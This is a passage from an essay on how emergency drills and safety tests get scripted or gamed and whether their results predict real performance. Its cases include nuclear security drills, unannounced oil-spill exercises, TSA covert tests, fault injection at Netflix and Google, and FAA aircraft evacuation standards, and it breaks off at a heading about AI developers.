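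Even a step that officials had rehearsed could fail in practice. In Japan's 2010 national drill, Prime Minister Naoto Kan received a report and a proposal from a minister and declared a nuclear emergency, according to *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill*, from the Prime Minister's Office. In March 2011, his office took two hours to issue the declaration after the plant's operator reported that conditions required it. NAIIC found that Kan was not fully aware that the response couldn't start properly without the declaration. He had probably learned from the drill how to make it, but not why it was needed.

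### Who gains from an easy test

The organisation being tested has the clearest motive to script an exercise. Wackenhut's fee at Oak Ridge depended partly on how the government judged its performance, and the company also helped plan the tests in which its guards defended the site. The DOE Office of Inspector General recommended reconsidering both the fee and the company's role in planning. Individual employees may have smaller reasons, such as tiredness. In another review, the office found that some guards had signed attendance lists for refresher training they never received, at a time when guards were working excessive overtime.

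Controllers and evaluators usually have no fee at stake, but they do have a timetable to keep. Controllers also have a reason to give hints, because hints keep everyone busy and earn thanks, while a controller who lets the exercise collapse has to explain why it cost so much and gave people so little practice. Evaluators who helped plan the exercise, as the lead evaluator does in FEMA's system, may also see its collapse as their own failure.

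Regulators have reasons to avoid hard tests. A spectacular failure raises the question of why they approved the plan, and may oblige them to close a plant or alarm the public. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began reviewing its disaster-prevention guidelines in 2006. According to NAIIC, the safety commission feared that extra protection would worry residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe, and that their worries would strengthen opposition to a plutonium fuel project. This fear was about guidelines, but a realistic evacuation drill would have made it stronger.

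The US Energy Department both owns the weapons plants and oversees their security, which gives it an incentive to make security tests easier. *Championing Responsible National Security Policy*, a brief by the campaign group POGO, accuses the department's bureaucracy of doing this instead of fixing problems. But Y-12 is also a counterexample, because the department's own site manager questioned the guards' perfect score there in 2003. He had a prediction to compare the four wins with, and without it the result would probably have looked like good news.

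### The case for a script

Safety is the best reason to script part of an exercise. Nobody should release radiation to make a drill realistic, or leave a reactor unguarded while its guards fight a mock attack. Seafarers have died in lifeboat drills that were only slightly more realistic than necessary.

The need to coordinate many agencies is another good reason to script an exercise. In November 2005 nearly 2,000 people took part in a drill at Japan's Mihama nuclear plant, the first live drill under a new civil protection law. According to a leaked cable, U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *Japan Conducts Nuclear Terrorism Drill at Plant on Sea of Japan Coast* (2006), an American diplomat who watched the drill found it "a bit too scripted and perfect". Officials had instructions for even the smallest details of their actions, and the scenario contained no surprises. But one participant defended the detailed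 instructions because so many organisations were working together for the first time, and considered their smooth communication an achievement.

A script makes sense for a first drill, because people who have never met need to learn who calls whom before anyone tests whether they can manage when a call fails. It also saves money, because 40 agencies can agree in advance when each will be needed instead of keeping everyone waiting all day. Scripting makes training repeatable too, so an instructor can give every crew the same accident and see which ones struggle.

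Most of these reasons justify controlling the conditions of the exercise more than controlling the response. Every crew can face the same pump failure at 10:00 without warning and be free to mishandle it. Safety controllers can forbid participants to touch valves and still record that they walked to the wrong one. People need to follow written actions only in the first-time drill, which is better described as a rehearsal.

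Repetition also causes problems, because people learn the scenario along with the skill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2012) found that American plant staff and local officials had become so used to drills ending in evacuation that they decided to evacuate long before the information supported it. In a real accident, an unnecessary evacuation could have put people at risk on the roads. The same staff and officials would have looked fast and decisive in any exercise that did end in evacuation.

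### Whether anyone could have failed

An exercise's value as evidence depends on whether the participants could have failed and whether the record would have shown it, so a scripted exercise can still be useful and a surprise exercise can still be unsound. An outsider can ask the planners to name a mistake that a participant could plausibly have made and that no controller would have corrected. The outsider can also ask where the evaluators would have recorded the mistake and who could have removed it before publication.

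Millennium Challenge met the first condition at its start, when Red could sink the fleet. It then failed the second, because the control group replaced the result and Van Riper's detailed objections stayed classified for more than twenty years. At Y-12 the guards could still have lost, but the leak made a loss less likely, and nobody can now measure by how much.

At Mihama, the scenario called for a siren at 8:00 to warn local residents, but the diplomat and his companions, in nearby Tsuruga, heard nothing. The organisers had only assumed that a siren sounded, so the drill could not have shown whether the siren worked.

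## Unannounced tests and other safeguards against staging

A company that doesn't know a test is coming can't pick its best crew for it or do much of the other special preparation that weakens exercises as evidence. But a controller can still give hints, and a manager can still explain a failure away. Those problems need other safeguards, such as outside scorers and a second test after repairs.

### Oil-spill exercises without warning

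The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore oil and gas production in the United States, tests companies with "government-initiated unannounced exercises". *BSEE Has Opportunities To Help Industry Improve Oil Spill Preparedness* (2018), a report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. BSEE tells the company's designated official that an imaginary spill has begun. The company must then notify the authorities, mobilise its equipment and show that it is using its resources properly for that spill. Sometimes crews must put equipment in the water. A BSEE analyst gives a spoken assessment at the end and a written one later.

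Companies evaluate and certify most of their scheduled spill exercises themselves under joint federal guidelines (U.S. Coast Guard, *2016 National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (PREP) Guidelines*). The regulator scores surprise exercises, and the company pays for them. A company can refuse to take part in one only if specific conditions could compromise safety, according to BSEE's *Exercise Compliance*.

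BSEE ran 28 of these exercises in 2018 and 2019, 11 of them full-scale. BSEE's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020) reports that in some, members of the company's response team let the first call go to voicemail because they thought the unfamiliar number was a spam caller. An announced exercise would probably have missed this, because the team would have been expecting the call. Some teams also struggled to find accurate records for older wells. With a week's notice, they would have had time to find them.

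Other faults would have appeared even if the drills had been announced. One operator's underwater vehicle had no independent power supply, so it couldn't work the valves that seal the well during a simulated power cut. BSEE also sometimes saw prompting, or "over-coaching", even in unannounced drills.

A surprise exercise also tests the regulator. The Inspector General's staff watched two exercises in the Gulf of Mexico in which the companies rang BSEE to report the spill. In one, several calls went to voicemail and nobody responded for 30 minutes. In the other, nobody answered or ever called back. BSEE argued that the delay would not have affected a real response, because a company must start work on a spill immediately. That is a fair point about the clean-up, but a regulator should still be reachable when a company reports a spill. BSEE's headquarters ordered its regions in 2019 to make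 sure somebody was always available. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement Made Progress in Implementing Corrective* (2022) found that two of the three regions still had no final procedure in April 2022. BSEE later issued the missing directives.

Surprise wears off during a long exercise. WorkBoat, a trade magazine, describes one that began on 24 May, when a response team in Houston was activated, and continued on 1 June, when equipment was deployed. The activation could have caught the team unprepared, but the company then had a week to get its equipment ready.

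### When a surprise becomes predictable

Companies can anticipate tests that follow a regular schedule. In 2018 the Inspector General wanted BSEE to test every company within a set period. BSEE's later manual set no maximum time between exercises, so that companies could not predict the next one, and the Inspector General accepted this in 2022.

The Gulf of Mexico had about 80 operators and an average of 17 surprise exercises a year. Testing the operators in turn would take nearly five years, and for most of that time each would know that it was not due for a test. If BSEE drew 17 names at random every year, every operator could be tested in any year, but about 30 per cent would go untested for five years (0.79⁵). BSEE instead chooses companies by risk, considering factors such as poor results in an earlier exercise, a revised plan or a long gap since the last test.

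BSEE normally waits 36 months after an exercise before testing a facility again, though it can return sooner if the results were poor, a real incident went badly or a new concern arises. The Coast Guard, which tests vessels and the shore facilities that load and unload them, exempts a vessel for 36 months after it passes, according to its *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY25* (2024). The exemption rewards good preparation and spares companies repeated costs, but it also lets them know when they can let standards slip without being caught by a test.

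The problem is worst in small ports. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) sets quotas that add up to about 140 exercises a year, with a maximum of four for each local command. Commands with 12 or fewer facilities are to test them in rotation. With 12 facilities and four exercises a year, a strict rotation takes three years, so a facility that passes can expect its next test just as its exemption runs out. A simple remedy would be to reserve one exercise in four for a facility drawn at random, even if it passed last month, but this would require changing the exemption.

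The Coast Guard's written standard is demanding. A company handling most kinds of oil must have its floating barriers in place within one hour and its skimmers, which collect the oil, within two. It gets no credit for only bringing the equipment to the quayside. However, the Coast Guard treats these times as planning criteria and lets local commands allow some extra time, so two commands could grade the same performance differently.

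Companies and their contractors also choose much of the equipment that crews deploy in their own scheduled exercises. The guidelines call for rotating crews and equipment, on the theory that if a representative sample works, the rest probably does too. This holds only if nobody picks the sample for its condition. If a contractor has 100 sections of barrier and ten are torn, an inspector who draws five at random has about a 42 per cent chance of finding a torn one, but a contractor who knows which sections are torn can leave them all out.

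A company that fails an unannounced exercise may have to revise its plan or pass another one. BSEE can also suspend its approval of the plan and shut down the operation until the company complies. In 2018 its staff preferred to issue milder notices for rule breaches because suspension was such a blunt remedy. The Coast Guard doesn't count a retest in the same year towards a command's quota. This stops commands from filling the quota with repeat visits, but it also means that scorers who record a failure create extra work for themselves.

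### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

In a covert test, the people being tested don't know that it is happening. Auditors working for the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general have posed as passengers and tried to get forbidden items past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air travellers. The main official account of their 2015 tests is *TSA*, the inspector general's testimony to a House committee (Roth, 2015).

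Roth's staff ran multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. The testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training", and they tested the checkpoint as a whole. Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. He blamed technology, procedures and human error.

Roth gave no failure rate, because the government classifies the results as secret. The famous figure comes from the press. The Washington Free Beacon's *Problems Persist in TSA Efforts to Protect Air Passengers* reported that screeners missed more than 95 per cent of the mock weapons and explosives, and a news story linked by 50SkyShades, an aviation website, gave the count as 67 failures in 70 tests. If that count is right and the tests were independent, the screeners' true detection rate was probably between 1 and 12 per cent.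 Even 12 per cent would be dreadful, so the reported figure is at least consistent with the official description.

The result is worse for the TSA because the testers were accountants. A checkpoint that fails to stop special forces may still stop most criminals, but the TSA can't offer that defense when accountants get through. If the screeners had done well, the choice of testers would have made the result less impressive, since catching amateurs is little evidence that screeners can catch a trained attacker.

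Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the inspector general's findings didn't surprise the TSA, because its own covert tests had produced similar results. The agency already had the evidence, but now outsiders had it too. Within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results, the homeland security secretary called in the TSA's leaders and ordered an immediate plan of action. The Washington Times (2015) links the disclosure of the failures that June to the removal of the agency's acting director.

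Repeated covert tests can also show whether a repair worked. In 2014 the auditors tested the screening of checked baggage and found no improvement since their 2009 report, despite more than $550 million invested in between. A list of completed purchases would have suggested progress. A covert test shows that a bag got through but not which machine or person missed it, so somebody still has to find the cause. The auditors found that the TSA had no process for identifying why its equipment failed a test.

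Keeping the results secret is reasonable while the weakness remains, since publishing them would help a real attacker. But travellers then cannot judge whether screening has improved. After a later round of tests, a member of Congress called the classified briefing "disturbing", according to International Airport Review. Publishing an annual figure after a delay, without the methods used, would give the public much more information while helping attackers little.

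### Breaking live computer systems on purpose

Engineers can introduce a real fault into a computer system and then remove it, which is seldom possible with a reactor or an oil well. Netflix made this practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program it began using around 2010. The program switches off some of the company's live servers at random. If the service is well designed, other servers take over and customers notice nothing.

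Everyone at Netflix knows that Chaos Monkey exists, but they don't know which server it will shut down next. This removes the incentive to prepare for one particular test, because the only preparation that helps is to build every service so that it can lose a server. Chaos Monkey normally runs during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the consequences, so it doesn't show how the company would cope at night with half the staff on holiday.

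Netflix later built a more careful method for testing larger faults. It sends a small share of its customers to servers with an injected fault and an equal share to normal servers, then compares how many people in each group manage to start a video. If the first group does clearly worse, software stops the experiment. Without the control group, a drop in video starts could be mistaken for an effect of the fault, because the number of people watching rises and falls all day.

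A small trial can do much less damage than the failure it prevents. Suppose a hidden fault would one day stop the whole service for an hour. A test that exposes the fault by cutting off 1 per cent of customers for ten minutes does one six-hundredth of the damage. That advantage disappears if the fault can spread from the test group to everyone else.

In September 2014 Amazon, which hosted Netflix's servers, had to restart many of its machines at short notice. Netflix reported that this affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers, that 22 of them failed to restart, and that customers lost no service. It credited its regular fault injection. Netflix was describing its own success, and redundant servers might have been enough without the drills, but its engineers had good reason to expect the redundancy to work because they had tested it.

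Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, which dates from 2006, tests people as well as machines. In an annual event lasting several days, organisers stage disasters such as the loss of a data centre or an earthquake that cuts off the company's headquarters. Some tests disconnect live systems, while others check whether an office can make decisions when the people who usually make them are unreachable. A central team watches for real harm and can reverse a test.

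Google also uses planned failures to expose overreliance on a dependable system. Chubby, an internal system on which many others depend, was so reliable that other teams began to assume it would never fail. If Chubby goes a whole quarter without enough real downtime, its engineers take it offline for a while, within the limits they have promised its users. Teams that rely on it too heavily then discover the problem at a time when someone can restore Chubby in minutes.

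### Simulated attacks on European banks

Since January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required large banks and certain other financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least once every three years. Hired attackers try to break into the firm's live systems using methods that criminals or hostile states would use against it. The test builds on TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018.

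The firm picks the critical functions to test, such as payments, and its supervisor approves the choice. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how. The testers use this research to write attack scenarios, then spend at least 12 weeks trying to reach agreed targets. The firm's defenders aren't told. If the testers get stuck, the organisers can help them past an obstacle so that they can test the rest of the defences, but the report must record that help.

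Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. Its members need enough authority to intercept an alarm before a colleague calls the police or shuts down the payment system. They can also suspend the test if it threatens to cause real damage. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

The largest banks must hire outside testers, whereas American nuclear plants face mock attackers from their own industry. A bank still pays its testers and may hire them again, so they are not wholly independent. The supervisor limits this problem by approving the scope of the test, so the bank can't direct its testers only to its strongest systems.

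The test has no pass mark, which encourages banks to choose hard scenarios and report weaknesses honestly. But outsiders therefore have no pass rate to track, and the detailed results remain confidential.

### Who knows, who can stop it and what follows

| Programme | Who knows beforehand | Who can stop it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise oil-spill exercises | The agencies that plan them | The company can decline on safety grounds | A retest, a revised plan or penalties; BSEE can halt operations |
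| Covert checkpoint tests | The auditors, but not the screeners | Roth describes no stop rule | A plan of action; detailed results stay secret |
| Netflix and Google fault injection | Staff know that faults will come, but not which | The organisers, or software that monitors the service | Engineers repair the fault; no outside penalty |
| European bank tests | The control team, the testers and the supervisor | The control team | A repair plan for the supervisor; no pass or fail |

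Someone must be able to stop a live test, but they could also use that power to avoid failing it. A bank's control team, for example, could suspend an attack an hour before it reached the payment system and call the stop a precaution. The simplest defence is to write down the conditions for stopping beforehand, tell the supervisor about every stop, and record an interrupted test as incomplete. The people who can stop the test must also be reachable throughout, which for a bank means nights and weekends for three months.

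### What surprise costs

Unannounced tests can cause serious accidents when people mistake them for real emergencies. On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile-warning drill at a change of shift. The recorded message contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also "this is not a drill". One officer believed the threat was real and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. American communications regulators found that the incoming supervisor had thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, so nobody was properly supervising the people who received the message.

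A surprise drill could have tested the same officers safely if their equipment had been unable to send a real alert, or if sending one had required a second person's confirmation. Surprise is more dangerous in an armed setting, because a guard who doesn't know about a mock attack may fire live ammunition. For this reason, guards at American nuclear plants know roughly when to expect a mock attack.

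People can also mistake a real emergency for a test. Bank staff who know that hired attackers may be in the network could assume that a strange login is part of the test and delay responding. The control team has to check quickly which attacks are part of the test, but it should not tell the defenders what it finds until they have responded.

Organisers can also cause confusion. In several large oil-spill exercises, companies mistook BSEE's evaluators for participants, which delayed the exercise. In others, the company asked for so much information that the overwhelmed controllers departed from the script and confused their own colleagues. BSEE planned to separate the roles and to consider identifying people with vests or badges. Such mistakes are more likely in unannounced exercises because nobody can brief the company beforehand.

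Surprise tests can damage employees' trust in their employer. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent employees a fake message offering a holiday bonus, to see who would click on it. About 500 did, and the company later apologised. The test was realistic, since criminals send such messages, but an employee who feels tricked may be slower to report the next mistake. Roth wanted TSA staff to be able to point out risks "without fear of retribution", and covert tests undermine that aim if managers use them mainly to find someone to punish.

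Finally, people learn to recognise tests. They notice an unfamiliar boat at the dock or calculate when an exemption expires, and heavy penalties give them more reason to do so. Testers can vary the time, staff and method, and ask participants afterwards when they first suspected a test. If most of them guessed within minutes, evaluators should report the result as closer to that of an announced test.

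### When to announce the test

An announced test is better when realism matters more than surprise. Norwegian researchers release 100 to 150 cubic metres of real oil into the North Sea each year to study how to recover it. They can do this only after a rigorous permit process. In American surprise exercises, responders cannot burn oil or use real dispersants, the chemicals that break up a slick, so aircraft spray water instead.

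Safety is another reason to give notice, because crews need time to check a lifeboat's hooks before lowering it with people aboard. Very complex deployments also need planning. BSEE has tested two companies without warning on deploying capping stacks, the heavy assemblies that seal a blown-out well. According to Guice Offshore, a vessel company, each had to lower one onto a simulated wellhead in about 6,000 feet of water, and BSEE called the initial results successful. But the joint guidelines say that BSEE will consult the industry on planning such deployments whenever possible, which necessarily reduces the surprise.

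Announced tests are also useful for measuring what an organisation can do at its best. If a hand-picked crew fails after a month's preparation, an ordinary crew would almost certainly fail too, so a surprise test would add little. It makes sense to start with announced tests and move on to surprise tests once people can pass them.

Organisers can announce the date of an exercise and still keep its content secret. Under the federal guidelines, a few members of an offshore company's response team may help design its annual exercise, but no participant may see the script beforehand. The company can book the helicopters and warn the neighbours, while the people in the command post still have to work out what has gone wrong.

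## Whether test results predict real responses

Even an honest, unannounced test can be a poor guide to what happens in a real emergency. Very few researchers have checked how well tests predict performance by comparing organisations' results with how they later responded to actual emergencies. Most studies are instead about whether taking part in exercises improves people's responses. That is a separate question, because practice could help everyone equally, in which case the scores would not predict who will cope, and an exercise that taught nobody anything could still identify the weak teams.

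### What the reviews counted

Researchers who study health exercises often sort outcomes into four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick devised for judging training courses. "Reaction" is whether participants valued the exercise, and "learning" is what they knew or could do by the end of it. "Behaviour" is whether they acted differently in their work, and "results" is whether that helped anyone, for instance by keeping more patients alive. Organisers can measure the first two by the end of the exercise, but measuring the last two usually requires a real emergency.

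*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters and Mass-Casualty Incidents* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 studies selected from 5,488 articles. Fifteen measured learning and seven measured participants' reactions. Only one measured behaviour and results, during a school shooting in Colorado six months after an exercise. All 20 were observational, and their measures differed too much to combine. Pek and colleagues still describe simulation as generally effective, but this mostly means that participants learned something or thought the day worthwhile. Some of the learning measures were fairly strict, such as the share of simulated casualties that responders put in the right order for treatment. But responders earned those scores during the exercise, so the scores don't show what the same people would do later.

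Skryabina and colleagues' review *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (2017) found that participants felt better prepared and understood their roles better, and that organisations discovered gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies looked at long-term effects on working practices or on a real response. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) still called the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". This second review looked for ways to design better exercises. Ten of its 15 studies evaluated a single exercise, often using the reflections of the people who had designed it, and only two adequately reported every point of method the reviewers checked.

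Gains in confidence are the hardest to interpret. A nurse whose instructor praises her will feel readier whether or not she has become faster, and overconfidence could even stop her from checking her instructions. Countries that held joint exercises reported that these had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa*. But the countries were judging themselves. Participants also gave the exercises their lowest rating for identifying key gaps, which is awkward because finding faults is one of the best reasons to hold an exercise. (Evaluators may have seen gaps that the participants missed.)

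### Manchester, two months after two exercises

The best-documented comparison between exercises and a real response comes from the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and left 116 needing hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health staff in the city had held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and a live exercise called Socrates, which simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack with 187 casualties. Both used a new plan for sharing casualties among hospitals.

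Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident*, surveyed 86 responders, nearly all from Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their training higher than the 50 who had not (3.61 against 3.06), a difference unlikely to be due to chance even allowing for the 18 comparisons in the same table. But the two groups rated their own performance during the incident almost the same (4.06 and 3.94), and about nine in ten in each group said that their role had been clear.

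The interviews are more favourable. One clinician said they had learned from Socrates to leave operating theatre space for head injuries, and that this changed which patients went to surgery first. Staff had also fixed blood supply problems that the exercise had exposed. Another interviewee said managers would not have dared to use the new casualty plan that night without the results from Socrates. People are less likely to imagine specific changes like these than a general feeling of readiness.

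The exercises may also have helped staff who missed them. Some said they were glad to work beside colleagues who had practised and knew what to do. If so, the survey would understate the benefit, because the untrained group gained from the training too. On the other hand, keen and capable staff may be more likely both to volunteer for exercises and to answer surveys. The study relied on what responders said about themselves three to seven months afterwards, so the researchers overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence". The findings support the claim that a recent, similar exercise can improve particular decisions. The researchers didn't compare exercise scores with performance in the real response, so the study can't show whether one predicts the other.

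### The 90-second aircraft test

Since 1967, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required aircraft makers to show in a test that everyone aboard a new model with more than 44 passenger seats can get out within 90 seconds. The FAA introduced the rule after a 1965 crash at Salt Lake City killed 43 people.

In a full aircraft evacuation demonstration, volunteers fill every seat in a cabin lit only by its emergency lights, with bags, pillows and blankets scattered in the aisles. Only half the exits work, and the volunteers don't know which. At least 40 per cent of the volunteers must be women, and at least 15 per cent must be women over 50. Nobody may be under 12, and dolls stand in for babies. There is no smoke, and nobody tries to carry a suitcase out.

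A manufacturer may calculate the result from earlier demonstrations and tests of parts such as doors and slides instead of running a live trial. Suppose a door and its slide take 12 seconds to be ready, and one person a second then goes through. In 90 seconds, 78 people can leave through that door, and 312 through four such doors. If the actual rate is 10 per cent lower, the same 312 people need almost 99 seconds. The method is cheap and injures nobody, but a small error in the assumed rate can make a design that would fail appear to pass.

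*FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection and Analysis* (US Transportation Department, Office of Inspector General, 2020) reviewed 43 demonstrations and 29 analyses completed between 1966 and 2017. From 2010 onwards, manufacturers ran only two demonstrations and submitted nine analyses. The FAA set no limit on the age of the data used in analyses, and an aircraft model it certified in 2018 relied partly on a demonstration from 1974. One manufacturer used figures about 12 years old to show that a particular door passed, but the door would have failed with figures about three years old. Another manufacturer left out the time its flight attendants took to leave, because they had first walked through the cabin to check it. That omission is easier to defend, since the manufacturer said that crews would skip this check in an unplanned evacuation.

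Nineteen of the 29 analyses were used to raise the number of seats. For example, Boeing raised the 777's limit from 440 to 550 passengers by adding a pair of exits and reusing data from an earlier demonstration.

### How long real evacuations take

The inspector general's staff also read 40 accident and incident reports from 2008 to 2018. They could work out an evacuation time from only seven, and the times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes. Five of the seven reports were about accidents, and all five of those evacuations took longer than 90 seconds.

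| Flight | People aboard | Time (min:s) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Airways 1549, 2009 | 155 | 3:00 | Passengers tried to take bags |
| Delta 1086, 2015 | 132 | 5:00 | Cabin crew and pilots coordinated badly; passengers took bags and used phones |
| British Airways 2276, 2015 | 170 | 2:32 | Cabin crew and pilots did not communicate; an engine was still running |
| Dynamic 405, 2015 | 101 | 1:48 | Attendants heard no signal to evacuate; passengers tried to take bags |
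| American 383, 2016 | 170 | 2:11 | Attendants could not reach the cockpit; an engine was still running; passengers took bags |

Most of these times are estimates, though Flight Safety Foundation cites an official figure of about 2 minutes 21 seconds for the American flight. The gap is still too wide to be explained by timing errors. Evacuating 170 people from the British Airways 777 took a minute longer than the standard allows for a cabin more than twice as full. Much of the difference probably arose before anyone reached a door. A demonstration starts on a signal, whereas in these accidents pilots and attendants had to agree that an evacuation was necessary and then tell each other.

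The FAA replied that the 90-second standard is a benchmark under fixed conditions, not a forecast. In a real accident, it argued, what matters is whether

time needed to get out < time before the cabin becomes deadly.

Fire-resistant materials and stronger seats give people more time to escape, and the FAA has tightened its rules on both repeatedly. A 2024 collision at Tokyo's Haneda Airport supports the FAA's argument for these rules. Passengers and crew took between 11 and 18 minutes to leave Japan Airlines Flight 516, according to CBS News' *Sens. Duckworth, Baldwin call on FAA to study impact of reduced flight attendant staffing*, yet everyone aboard the airliner survived. At Manchester Airport in 1985, a faulty door and cramped access to the exits delayed an evacuation, and 55 people died.

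This is a good defence of the standard as a way to make manufacturers build wide aisles and reliable doors. But the FAA also uses the test to set how many people an aircraft may carry, and that use depends on whether cabins that do better in the test also empty faster in accidents. The FAA had no systematic process for collecting data that could show whether they do.

### Trials with narrower seats

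Passenger groups had complained that people were getting larger and seats closer together. In 2018 the FAA replied that manufacturers had run full evacuation demonstrations with every row 28 inches apart, and named the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A320. The inspector general found that both demonstrations had used wider spacing. Of the 30 reports that mentioned spacing, only one described a cabin with 28 inches throughout.

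Congress ordered the FAA to set minimum seat dimensions, and between November 2019 and January 2020 FAA researchers timed volunteers leaving a mock cabin with different seat widths and spacings. They concluded that the seats airlines were then using did not slow an evacuation. The volunteers included no children, older people or disabled people, and they carried no luggage. A National Academies committee called the trials "a missed opportunity" to learn how seat size affects a person's ability to leave a row, according to JDA Solutions' *CAMI's gets Seat Safety advice from National Academies on width/pitch test*. The committee suggested using the videos to time people of different sizes. That would help because a queue at the door can hide a delay at the seat. If someone takes three extra seconds to stand up but would otherwise have spent them waiting in the aisle, the total evacuation time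 doesn't change.

Computer models could include frail passengers and smoke without hurting anyone. ScienceAlert's *The Most Efficient Way to Evacuate a Plane, According to Science* describes a 2026 simulation of an A320 with fires in both engines. The fastest of 27 evacuations took 141 seconds, and the slowest, which had a high proportion of passengers over 60, took 218.5 seconds. These figures depend on the accuracy of the assumptions about walking speed and behaviour. By 2020 the FAA had not certified any aircraft by computer model, because it lacked the real data to validate one.

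The 90-second rule remains in place. The FAA sent Congress a review of evacuation certification almost two and a half years after the deadline (FAA 2022). Congress then ordered a new evacuation study, due in May 2025, that would account for luggage and for young, old and disabled passengers. Two senators complained in 2026 that the FAA still had not finished it. They also objected that the agency lets airlines fly some wide-bodied aircraft with fewer attendants than exit doors. CBS News reports that American Airlines passed an FAA-observed demonstration with seven attendants on an aircraft with eight doors. All seven were healthy, so the demonstration did not show what would happen if one were hurt, which was the senators' concern.

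### The World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001

The World Trade Center in New York was evacuated once before it held regular drills and once after, which seems to allow a comparison. In February 1993 a truck bomb under the towers cut the power and filled the stairwells with smoke, and some people took more than four hours to get out. The owner then improved the stairwell lighting, added luminous markings, organised fire wardens and held regular drills. On 11 September 2001 the towers stood for 56 and 102 minutes after the aircraft struck them, and almost everyone below the damaged floors escaped.

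The official investigation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, gives reasons to doubt that drills explain the difference. NIST held more than 1,000 new interviews with survivors, 803 of them by telephone, and asked how many fire drills they had attended in the previous year. About two-thirds had attended at least one, and nearly all of those had learned where the nearest stairwell was. But slightly more than half of all the survivors had never used a stairwell in the towers before that day. The drills had therefore given people much more practice in finding the stairs than in going down them.

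Several other things had changed since 1993, and any of them could account for much of the improvement, so their effects are hard to separate. The stairs were better lit, and many people remembered the bombing and left without waiting for instructions. The towers were also less than half full because it was early in the working day. NIST estimated that if they had been full, about 14,000 people might have died, because the stairs could not have carried everyone out in time.

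Location affected survival more than practice did. In the north tower, every stairwell was blocked for people above the impact, so practice could not have saved them. Nearly everyone below the impact lived, whether or not they had attended a drill. Practice had the best chance of saving lives in the south tower, where people on the upper floors had about 16 minutes to leave between the two impacts. Someone there who had learned to start walking at once might have survived because of it. But NIST's statistical models of why people delayed depend largely on survivors' accounts, and people who died because they delayed could not be interviewed.

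Evacuation speed is hard to predict even in an ordinary drill. NIST researchers studied three fire drills and found that the factors engineers normally use, such as crowding and stair shape, explained only about 13 per cent of the differences in speed, according to EHS Today's *NIST Conducts Stairwell Evacuation Study*.

### Missing cases and rare emergencies

Interviewing only survivors can make a drill look more or less useful than it was. If two-thirds of survivors had attended a drill, this suggests a benefit only if the share was lower among comparable people who died, and nobody knows that share.

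Selective publication can distort the record in a similar way. Suppose 40 hospitals hold exercises, and half of the exercises do some good. If 80 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures reach a journal, readers see 16 successes and four failures, and conclude that exercises work four times out of five. The size of this bias is unknown, but the people who write up exercises have often organised them, and few organisers want to report that their own exercise did no good.

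The biggest obstacle is that there are too few emergencies to study. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and had plenty of anecdotes about better responses, but little systematic data. Suppose that hospitals that pass an exercise handle 80 per cent of real disasters well, and hospitals that fail handle 60 per cent well. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 80 disasters in each group. If each of 200 hospitals had a one in 50 chance of a disaster in any year, there would be four a year on average, and the study would take about 40 years, by which time hardly anyone who took the original test would still work there.

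### What a convincing study would compare

A convincing study would start with exercise scores that outside evaluators recorded before any emergency, including those of places that failed. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a good response, such as the time from the first call until the first patient reaches an operating theatre. When an emergency came, people who didn't know the scores would judge the response from call logs and recordings instead of participants' memories. The researchers would then compare high and low scorers in emergencies of similar severity, and check whether the scores predicted anything that staffing and experience did not.

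Testing whether practice itself helps requires a different study design. Researchers could draw lots to decide which hospitals hold an exercise this year and which hold theirs next year, then compare how the two groups handle real incidents after the first group's exercises and before the second group's. Drawing lots would keep the keenest hospitals from all ending up in the first group.

Both designs become practical if researchers also use smaller emergencies, which are far more common. A hospital may go decades without a bombing but see several bad road accidents a year. Researchers would still have to check whether the scores predict the response less accurately in larger incidents.

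The gap in evidence is harder to excuse in aviation, where evacuations are frequent. An American study published in 2000 counted 42 aircraft evacuations in 16 months, a rate that would produce more than 300 in a decade. Regulators could group them by aircraft model and by whether there was a fire, then check whether the models that emptied fastest in certification also emptied fastest in service. This would require both regular evacuation data and a record of manufacturers' results, which the FAA agreed in 2020 to start collecting and keeping. American nuclear regulators could make a similar comparison sooner, because plants already score real emergency declarations by the same rules as drills. The regulators would only have to publish the two success rates separately.

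## What AI developers have promised, rehearsed and shown

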